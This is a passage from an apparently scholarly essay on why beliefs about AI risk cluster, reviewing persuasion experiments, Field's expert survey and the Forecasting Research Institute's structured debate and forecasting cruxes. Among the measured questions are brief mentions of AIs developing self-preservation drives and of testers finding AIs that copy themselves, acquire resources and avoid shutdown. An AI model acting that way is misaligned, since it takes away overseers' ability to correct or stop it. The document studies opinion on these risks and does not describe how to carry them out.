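The amount of spillover to expect depends on how strongly the attitudes are correlated. If the whole correlation between two attitudes came from the first influencing the second linearly, then moving the first by one standard deviation would move the second by *r* standard deviations. For the elite sample, with an average correlation of 0.22, spillover would be 22% of the direct effect. The estimate for that sample was 6.4%, but the confidence interval runs from about −26% to 26%, which includes 22%. The Mechanical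 Turk sample has a much narrower interval, with an upper limit of 8.7%, but its correlation of 0.06 implies spillover of only 6%. The experiment therefore rules out large spillover among opinions that were too weakly correlated to make it likely. Two beliefs about AI with a correlation of 0.6 would give a much sharper test.

Another of Coppock and Green's experiments tested more closely related attitudes, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. They asked whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, and for half the participants they specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". In a replication with about 2,950 people, these words raised agreement by 0.41 on a seven-point scale. If the correlations arose because attitudes to hiring influenced the other attitudes, and answers to all the questions were about equally spread out, agreement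 should have risen by 0.12 to 0.29 on three later questions about same-sex marriage and school prayer. It changed by 0.05, −0.01 and 0.02. But the added words may have changed the meaning of the question more than they changed people's attitudes, since a person can support an exception for religious employers without becoming more supportive of school prayer.

The last experiment repeated one by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, in which people saw a graph of income inequality in the United States. Stretching the vertical axis made the increase look dramatic, and the share of people who believed inequality had risen went up by 26 percentage points in the original and 23 in the repeat. Opinions about whether the economic system was fair barely changed in both experiments. This result is harder to dismiss, because many people did change their minds about a fact that seems relevant to fairness,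 although someone could believe inequality had risen and still think the system was fair because the rich had earned their gains.

### Replies on behalf of coherence

The opinion pieces changed minds for a month, but a few minutes of reading may not give people enough time to work out what a new belief implies for their others. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* calls this possibility "cognitive intractability". Coppock and Green mention an exception to the usual pattern. When canvassers talked to voters on their doorsteps about transgender rights, the voters' opinions on gay rights changed as well. The two subjects are closely related, but a personal conversation may also prompt people to make connections that an article doesn't.

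Researchers may also have looked for spillover between the wrong pairs of beliefs. The Niskanen Center's *how we connect our political beliefs* describes work by the psychologist Mark Brandt, who found that beliefs that go together across a society don't necessarily go together in individual people's minds, and that the links in people's minds better predict how opinions change. Correlations across the population could therefore be a poor guide to which AI beliefs would change together.

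A subtler problem is that the people who were easiest to persuade may have been those with the most loosely connected beliefs. Someone with a tightly organised worldview might reject an article on veterans' health care because accepting it would call their other beliefs into question. Coppock and Green acknowledge that they can't rule this out, but point out that the inequality graph moved a large share of participants, which makes it less likely that only people with loosely connected beliefs were persuaded.

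Experts might hold tighter bundles of beliefs than the public. The elite sample partly addresses this, since its members' opinions were more strongly correlated and still showed no detectable spillover. But its members followed politics closely, with 97% reading the news every day, and few are likely to have spent years thinking about issues such as Amtrak. Someone who has forecast AI progress, by contrast, will often have already worked out how a later arrival of advanced AI would affect the risk. In Field's survey, short readings produced no significant changes in AI experts' beliefs, so the survey couldn't show whether a change in one belief would have spread to others.

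Elites' opinions are very consistent, even if elites don't adjust one opinion when another changes. Coppock and Green suggest that this is because other people point out their inconsistencies. To test this, they found participants who had contradicted themselves, mostly by saying that they preferred a smaller government but wanted more spending on education. They pointed out the contradiction to a randomly chosen half. Among those who preferred a smaller government, average support for spending on five other things, from Social Security to foreign aid, fell from 0.32 to 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a replication, it fell from 0.23 to 0.08.

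In a related experiment, *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (2023) found that people gave more ideologically consistent answers after being reminded of ideological norms. It also found that a fair number of those with inconsistent preferences knew they were inconsistent.

These results partly support both explanations. People can make their opinions consistent when they notice a conflict, as the coherence explanation requires, but they may notice it only because somebody objects. In AI safety circles, someone who predicts superintelligence within three years and opposes any precautions can expect a friend to ask about it. The friend might be pointing out a real contradiction, or only that people in the group don't usually think this way.

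### Changing beliefs about AI

According to the distraction argument, more attention to extinction will mean less attention to present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

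Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. One result favoured the distraction argument, as the headlines in the second experiment lowered the expected impact of present harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed significance after correction, and the third experiment found a small, insignificant rise. People in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

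In the first experiment, the headlines raised the rating for present harms nearly two thirds as much as they raised the rating for existential risk, far more spillover than the opinion pieces produced. The simplest reason may be that a story about AI escaping human control makes AI seem powerful, and a powerful technology can do more harm of every kind. Hoes and Gilardi also found that the two kinds of risk formed separate clusters in people's answers, so readers were not just treating them as one.

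The experiments therefore provide no evidence that worrying about one risk by itself reduces worry about the other. If members of the AI safety and AI ethics communities play down each other's concerns, it is more likely because of how they judge the evidence or because the communities compete. But much of the distraction argument is about resources. A minister could read the headlines and worry equally about both risks, but would still have to divide a single budget between them.

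*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested a narrower change in belief and found mixed effects. The researchers gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short text about the energy AI consumes or the energy it can save. On a scale from −100 to 100, the text about energy consumption lowered people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points and their view of its effect on humanity by 10.5 points. It also lowered their view of AI's effect on their own life and work by nearly 6 points each, though these two results depended on which other variables the researchers controlled for. The text about energy savings raised the environmental rating by 21 points and had no significant effect on the other three ratings.

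Damage to the environment is damage to humanity, so some of the 10.5 points is close to logical entailment. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the negative text had wider effects because it discussed AI in general, while the positive one was mostly about energy efficiency in buildings. This would make sense if people were reasoning about the content, because AI's ability to run a heating system efficiently is little evidence about what it will do to anyone's job.

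### Arrival dates

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tried to change 2,440 American adults' beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive. Three groups each read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060 respectively, and a control group read no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that reading any forecast made people somewhat more worried about unemployment caused by technology, but a nearer date generally did not worry them more than a distant one. None of the dates changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining.

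We can't treat this result as evidence against a link between arrival dates and policy views, or other beliefs, because the experiment hardly changed the dates people expected. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), respondents who read a forecast did not meaningfully revise their views on when job losses would occur. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it more believable than the nearer ones. Menon and Zhang also asked about jobs, not catastrophe.

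Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned a trial that targets a different premise. They would show 1,500 people a video explaining how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated idea in economics, and then ask about jobs, redistribution and AI regulation. The trial was due to run in June 2026, and its registration lists no results. Viewers could reason from the videos about technology to a policy, so spillover, or its absence, would be easier to interpret.

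### Who endorses a position

The social explanation implies that people will judge the same claim about AI differently depending on who makes it. Brodeur and colleagues attributed their texts to either a scientist or a journalist, and this made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes they measured, people's interest in AI-enabled fridges. But this was a weak test of the social explanation, because most people don't see themselves as siding with scientists against journalists. Macy and colleagues, by contrast, used colours to show participants directly what their own party thought.

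Party labels may not yet do the same for AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. They ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and concluded that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. That would give parties a reason not to politicise it, but the finding wouldn't show whether people's beliefs about AI would line up with the rest of their politics if parties took sides anyway.

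People can also judge AI through more than one identity. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a trial scheduled for August to November 2026, asks some participants to reflect on their economic identity before they divide $100 among four organisations that address different consequences of AI. If such brief reflection changed which consequences people cared about, it would suggest that the same person could develop different sets of concerns around different people.

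In an experiment closer to the AI debate, participants who know of both Kokotajlo and Narayanan would read a claim on which the camps have no settled position, attributed at random to one of the two. If Weatherall and O'Connor are right about mistrust, Kokotajlo's admirers should find the claim less convincing when it is attributed to Narayanan, even if it is unrelated to the two men's disagreements.

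### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's opinions before and after the event.

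Eighty-nine people completed surveys both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. In the second survey, 54 people chose the same range as before, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

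Two other answers moved in the same direction. Average confidence in the estimate rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29). The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. That increase is weak evidence of spillover, since someone who has just heard that AI may kill everyone has heard a direct argument for making it a priority. The survey had no questions about arrival dates, AI welfare or present harms, so we don't know whether the other beliefs in the bundle changed.

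Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Before the event, familiarity with the arguments did not correlate significantly with people's estimates, but afterwards people who were more familiar with the arguments tended to give lower estimates. Reasoning could explain this, because newcomers were more likely to hear arguments that were new to them. Social influence could also explain it, if newcomers defer more readily to a speaker and to the people around them.

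Without a control group, it is unclear how much of the change was due to the event. Some people might have given a different answer because they had spent an hour thinking about the question. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to skip the second, the results overstate the effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates, although the surveys were anonymous. The audience had also chosen to attend, and 93% of the matched respondents already agreed about the global priority when they arrived.

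A control group that heard no talk would show whether the event changed minds, but not why. The organisers could have separated the effect of the arguments from that of the other attendees by randomly assigning people to watch in the hall or alone on a screen. If the people in the hall changed their views more, the presence of other attendees would be the likely reason.

### Strangers for minutes, colleagues for years

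People in a real community hear the same views repeatedly, so an effect too small for any of these experiments to detect could matter a great deal if it accumulated. Suppose that each article someone reads about AI timelines shifts their view on an unrelated AI question by 0.01 standard deviations, and that they read two a week. If the shifts never fade, they add up to about one standard deviation in a year. If each shift halves every week, the total never exceeds 0.04. A ten-minute experiment can't show which case is closer to the truth, and even Coppock and Green's follow-up after a month measures the effect of only one exposure.

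Extra time could strengthen either social influence or internal coherence. Colleagues who eat lunch together influence one another more than a coloured font does, and they also have longer to notice that two of their beliefs conflict. They know each other's arguments and past forecasts, and can check those forecasts as new AI systems appear. Macy and colleagues' participants had no evidence beyond the statement and its colour, so little could correct patterns that arose early by chance.

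Random assignment also removes self-selection, which matters in real communities. Macy and colleagues' participants couldn't choose their world or leave it, whereas people choose whether to join an AI safety organisation and how long to stay. The experiments can therefore show that influence can produce a bundle without selection, but not how much of the bundle at such an organisation came from influence and how much its staff brought with them.

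The null results on spillover generalise less well beyond the experiments than the positive results on influence. Macy and colleagues linked unrelated opinions using only a colour and a party label, so it would be surprising if years in a close community could never do the same. But a failure to revise related beliefs within ten minutes, or even a month, doesn't mean that people who think about AI for a living would fail to do so over several years. To find out, researchers would need to bring together people who already know the subject, give them weeks to argue, and ask them repeatedly about more than one belief.

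## Surveys and structured debates among AI experts and forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which 22 people spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 debating whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The participants had far longer to think than someone who reads an opinion piece in an experiment, and they made forecasts on dozens of questions. Field's survey required less of each person but included 111 AI experts. Neither project used a random sample, so some correlations between answers may reflect how the researchers recruited participants.

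### Nine statements about AI

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and estimates that 10% responded. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, 9% worked on AI safety and 8% did something else. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

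| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
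| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

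The answers formed two clusters. People who saw future AIs as tools also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn AIs off. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, AIs will develop drives of their own and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

However, the clusters are loose. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate those risks, at least 20% must have agreed with both. People in industry were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, but they also disagreed most strongly that safety work wastes time. If they had taken their opinions from a camp opposed to AI safety, we would expect them to be more hostile to safety work.

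The way Field chose the statements may have made the clusters tighter. The statements came from 42 interviews in which Vael Gates had asked AI researchers to respond to standard arguments for existential risk. Field used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to extract the main objections, then turned nine of them into statements, some in favour of AI safety and some against. Anyone who rejects a conclusion has a reason to favour every objection to it, so responses to a list of objections to one conclusion will tend to cluster.

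Views on policy divided the same way. People who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted anyone to build AGI rated it 1.8. But Field asked when people wanted AGI, not when they expected it. The only statement about arrival dates mixes a forecast with a judgment about priorities, since someone could expect AGI in 50 years and still think it worth worrying about now.

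### How much the safety researchers contribute

Safety researchers strongly rejected both the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated and the claim that we can always turn AIs off. Including them would make the two answers correlate even if they were unrelated among safety researchers and unrelated among everyone else. The correlation would be

r = p(1 − p) × D₁ × D₂ / (s₁ × s₂),

where *p* is the safety researchers' share of the sample, D₁ and D₂ are the differences between their average and everyone else's on the two statements, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of all the answers. Field's figures give a share of 0.093, differences of 1.72 and 1.62, and standard deviations of 1.19 and 1.32. The result is about 0.15. It could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.16, depending on how many safety researchers answered these questions and whether we count people with other careers.

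Field's diagram of the clusters links two beliefs only if their correlation is at least 0.25. The safety researchers' presence is therefore not enough to produce a link by itself, but it could account for more than half of the correlation required. If the correlation in the whole sample were exactly 0.25, the correlation within the two groups would average about 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a survey of this size.

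The calculation also depends on very few people. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of 1/7, rounded to two decimal places, so they probably come from seven respondents.

The calculation also doesn't rule out other effects of recruitment. Some academics may belong to the AI safety community without working in it, and could add to the correlation in the same way. If people with strong views in either direction were more likely to reply to Field's email, the sample would contain too few people with mixed opinions. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would make these two answers correlate because both statements express the same side's view.

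Both explanations predict whatever correlation remains, since believing that we can always turn AIs off is a reason to worry less. Views on AI welfare are a better test because they have no obvious connection with the risk of catastrophe. Field found that they barely correlated with other beliefs, but the safety researchers' average was about a point above everyone else's. By the same formula, this difference would create a correlation of about −0.11 between caring about AI welfare and thinking that the risks are overstated. So a small community could hold concern about AI welfare and concern about AI risk as a bundle, and a survey of AI experts in general would barely detect it.

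We would expect this pattern if the views had spread together within the AI safety community. But seven people, most of them from one fellowship, are weak evidence, and the fellows may have held both views when they applied. A survey of several hundred safety researchers could show whether the link holds across the community and whether it already exists among newcomers.

### What people had read

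Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the same was true of 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AIs as they become more capable than people). Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

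Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, reading the research might change several beliefs at once, as the coherence explanation implies. But people who are already worried have more reason to read the research, and people with friends in AI safety can pick up its terms and opinions together.

The safety researchers also affect this comparison. Only about 20 to 26 respondents could have known scalable oversight that well, so the 15% who agreed were three or four people. None of the seven safety researchers could have agreed, because a single rating of 4 would have put their average above 1.29. If all seven knew the term, a little over 20% of the other respondents who knew it agreed. That is still well below 41%, but the difference depends on a handful of people.

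The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with technical machine learning concepts, such as Markov random fields, than the others were. Field relates this to the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which considers the limits of very advanced systems and is more willing to use thought experiments. A preference for one approach could be a common cause of several of a person's beliefs about AI. It could also affect who their colleagues are, and so whose opinions they hear.

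Field also tried to change people's minds. Respondents read one of four passages, assigned at random:

- a summary of fears about AI alignment by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook
- a warning about new technologies by Bill Joy
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, for comparison

They rated the nine statements before and after. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the passages had an effect.

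Field takes this resistance as support for the idea that experts have robust, coherent worldviews, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. If the changes in people's ratings had a standard deviation of one point, a comparison between two passages would usually miss a true difference of less than about 0.6 points. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments moved opinions by about half that much. Even firm evidence of resistance would not establish its source, since people can hold on to a belief because it fits their other beliefs or because their friends share it.

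### Pessimism about more than AI

The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' debate came from the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting competitions. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. The experts also thought that extinction from nuclear weapons or biological threats was more likely than the superforecasters did, though the difference was largest for AI.

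Individual forecasters show a similar pattern. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), those who expect a biological catastrophe are also more likely to expect one from AI or nuclear weapons. Estimates were highly correlated even for risks that seem unrelated.

This kind of correlation is hard to explain by reasoning from one belief to another, but it has several other possible causes. General pessimism would raise a person's estimate of every risk. So would a reluctance to write down very small numbers, since someone who never goes below 1% will look worried about everything. Combining experts with superforecasters would also create a correlation, because the experts gave higher estimates for every risk. Including safety researchers had the same effect in Field's survey. Researchers who study existential risk may also have learned from one another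 to take all such risks seriously.

Some of these risks may also be less separate than they look. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated how much of the total risk of global catastrophe comes from AI. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Anyone who believes this has a reason to raise their estimate of pandemic risk along with their estimate of AI risk. Other experts considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right.

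*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives a reason to think the experts are too pessimistic. A superforecaster who is too optimistic in general will find out when their forecasts fail, whereas an expert's ordinary work may never correct their pessimism. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups have so far performed about equally overall, based on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups expected AI to reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad later than it did, the superforecasters in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

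### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately chose participants who disagreed about AI risk. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and Rosenberg and colleagues expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. To find this concerned group, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

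The participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they tried to summarise each other's views and find questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
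|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4 had also just come out, and there was no control group, so we can't tell whether the debate itself had any effect.

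Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of agreement. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists for the other side were close to the ones their opponents wrote for themselves. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its argument that humanity's survival would require many things to go right.

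Eight weeks of debate should have brought these groups closer if people kept their bundles of beliefs only because they had never heard the other side. But the debate gave people arguments and very little new evidence about AI, so someone who had already considered the arguments had no strong reason to change their mind. Stubbornness is also common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars were asked whether such a collaboration had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs, about 34% described a change, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

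### What would change their minds

The project's main aim was to find cruxes, meaning questions that events would mostly settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. The researchers chose 33 of about 250 ideas for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's thought on four questions.

The question whose answer was most likely to bring the groups' views closer together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AIs can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR is an organisation that tests AIs for dangerous capabilities.

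A participant from the concerned group, under the alias Yael, put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9%. This would rise to 30.5% if testers found these abilities and fall to 19.4% if they didn't. A sceptic, under the alias Blake, would stay at about 0.2% either way. The gap between them would therefore grow from about 23 percentage points to 30 in the first case and shrink to 19 in the second. Combining their forecasts gives about a 22% chance that testers will find the abilities, so on average the gap should shrink by about one point, or 5%. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the chance that Yael will become less worried.

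In the earlier example based on Freeborn's model, Ruth and Iain would have agreed about catastrophe as soon as they agreed about whether AI would have its own goals. None of the real cruxes would have brought the two groups into agreement like this. If testers found the dangerous abilities, the median estimates of catastrophe would still be 25% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. This counts against Freeborn's assumption that people share the same links between beliefs and differ only in their starting points. The evidence isn't conclusive, because 2030 may be too early to learn whether AIs will have dangerous goals of their own.

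There are other reasons why no single question accounted for much of the disagreement. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise that estimate above 1%. People may also imagine the same event differently. If told that an AI had resisted a shutdown, one person might picture it defying a government, while another might picture a harmless technicality.

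Resolving several cruxes might reduce the disagreement more than resolving one, but the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't know how strongly the cruxes are correlated. If ten cruxes each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, together they would remove about 40%, but if all ten measured nearly the same thing, they would remove little more than 5%.

The links between people's beliefs were also less settled than a diagram of their reasoning would suggest. One question asked how likely a later existential catastrophe would be if, by 2030, AIs had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the chance at 37%. When the researchers asked for about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, lower than the group's usual estimate. Individual answers varied enormously, so the median may not mean much.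 Still, even people who knew the subject well had apparently not worked out in advance how these beliefs fitted together. This makes it less surprising that there was a lack of spillover in Coppock and Green's experiments, which gave people only a few minutes.

For each group, the most informative question due to be settled by 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question said it would make no difference to them. The sceptics cared more about whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, which would raise their own median estimate to 1%.

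This looks like the mistrust in Weatherall and O'Connor's model, where agents discount reports from those who disagree with them. But people could also answer this way without copying their friends. If someone whose reasoning you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too. Rosenberg and colleagues think this interpretation is more likely, though they did not test it. The answers also concern only trust on the disputed question. To test whether mistrust links unrelated beliefs, we would need to know whether sceptics also discount alignment researchers' views on other subjects.

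### Where the groups agreed

The groups' median forecasts differed on only some questions about AI. If each group had a general attitude towards AI, the groups should have disagreed on nearly all of them.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive areas, by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Researchers find a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% |
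| One main US party's voters are at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority | 20% | 20% |
| Testers find AIs that can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| The US requires testing of AIs before release | 80% | 10% |
| Major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% |

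The sceptics gave a median 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, against the concerned group's 10%, so they were not simply doubtful about AI's abilities. The two groups disagreed more about whether AI would be dangerous and how much it would change the world, as we would expect if people were reasoning from a belief about loss of control. The forecasts of war are harder to explain this way, although the concerned group thought a war would make an AI catastrophe more likely.

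We can't use these forecasts to estimate how strongly beliefs correlate among experts in general. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited two opposed groups and left out people in the middle, which inflates the correlation between any two questions that divide the groups. By the formula used for Field's survey, if two equal groups differ by 1.5 standard deviations on each of two questions, the answers will correlate at about 0.56 even if they are unrelated within each group.

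### The arrival of powerful AI and its effects

Both groups expected AI to surpass people at most cognitive work by 2100, so much of their disagreement was about what would happen next. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450 and three sceptics said never. Sceptics argued that people would still be needed for a long tail of important tasks and that AI's physical abilities would lag behind its cognitive ones. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

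The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in human wellbeing, the median probability over the next thousand years was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. Some people who mainly expect AI's dangers to come later would therefore look unworried in a survey that asks only about this century.

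Economic growth gives the clearest example of a correlation that a direct inference can't explain. Every concerned participant thought growth of more than 15% in a year was more likely than any sceptic did, so expecting explosive growth went with expecting catastrophe. Yet both groups were divided over whether such growth would make catastrophe more or less likely. In the concerned group, six said less likely and five said more likely. Among the sceptics, two said less likely, five said more likely and four said it would make no difference.

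A single underlying belief could produce this pattern. Someone who expects AI to far surpass human abilities will expect both rapid economic growth and danger. Seeing that growth could still reassure them, because it would mean that people had built very powerful AI and survived for at least a year. One concerned participant gave this reason. But participants could also have picked up both expectations from the same social circle. Open Philanthropy, whose staff recommended some of the participants, had published a report on whether advanced AI could cause explosive economic growth.

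There is more direct evidence that experts connect the pace of AI progress with its risks. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert attributed 67% of the total risk of global catastrophe to AI if its abilities improve rapidly, but only about 30% if they improve slowly. If the risk from everything else were the same in both cases, the risk from AI would be nearly five times as high with rapid progress. Each expert considered both cases, so the difference can't come from comparing optimists in one community with pessimists in another. The figures don't show whether the experts worked out the connection themselves or learned it from colleagues.

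In the same report, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI by 2030. The groups in the 2023 debate had disagreed sharply about whether the US would require testing. The questions are different, but people who disagree about extinction can evidently agree about what governments will do.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts repeatedly. Its early results show how easily a survey can mislead people about forecasts of AI progress. In a November 2025 comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader objected that it had reported experts' probabilities for different scenarios without asking for them. The reader made a comparison with election models, where a candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote may have an 80% or 90% chance of winning. The institute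 changed its wording.

A panel like this could help distinguish coherence from social influence in a way that one-off surveys can't. If experts who came to expect faster progress also became more worried about catastrophe, while their views on unrelated questions such as AI welfare stayed the same, that would favour coherence. If their views on AI welfare changed too, social influence would become more plausible. Researchers would need to publish how each person's answers changed, because group averages can move together even when different people changed their minds on each question.

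### Different ways of judging an argument

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that part of the disagreement came from more general differences in outlook. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments are a poor way to predict the future. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and doubted that people could learn much about AI from past technologies. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that people would survive alongside AIs much smarter than they are.

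A participant called Teshi, from the concerned group, described how sceptics and concerned participants reach very different estimates. Sceptics ask what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If they think of five independent steps, each with a 30% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Concerned participants ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive. If that takes five independent successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves about a 67% chance of catastrophe. Two people who know the same facts about AI could therefore disagree because one lists the steps to catastrophe and the other lists the steps to survival.

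A habit of this kind could be a common cause of beliefs about many subjects. Someone who always asks what would have to go wrong will probably give low estimates for pandemics and nuclear war as well as for AI, which may help explain why estimates of unrelated risks correlate. Personality could also be a common cause. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which suggests they may be more conscientious. Early reviewers of the research guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences.

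The way participants were recruited makes it hard to tell these causes apart. Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters, and many of the concerned participants came through the effective altruism community, so the two groups differed in training, friends and professional habits as well as in their beliefs about AI. The sceptics may have reached their low estimates by relying on past trends, or they may have learned both the estimates and the reliance on trends from other forecasters.

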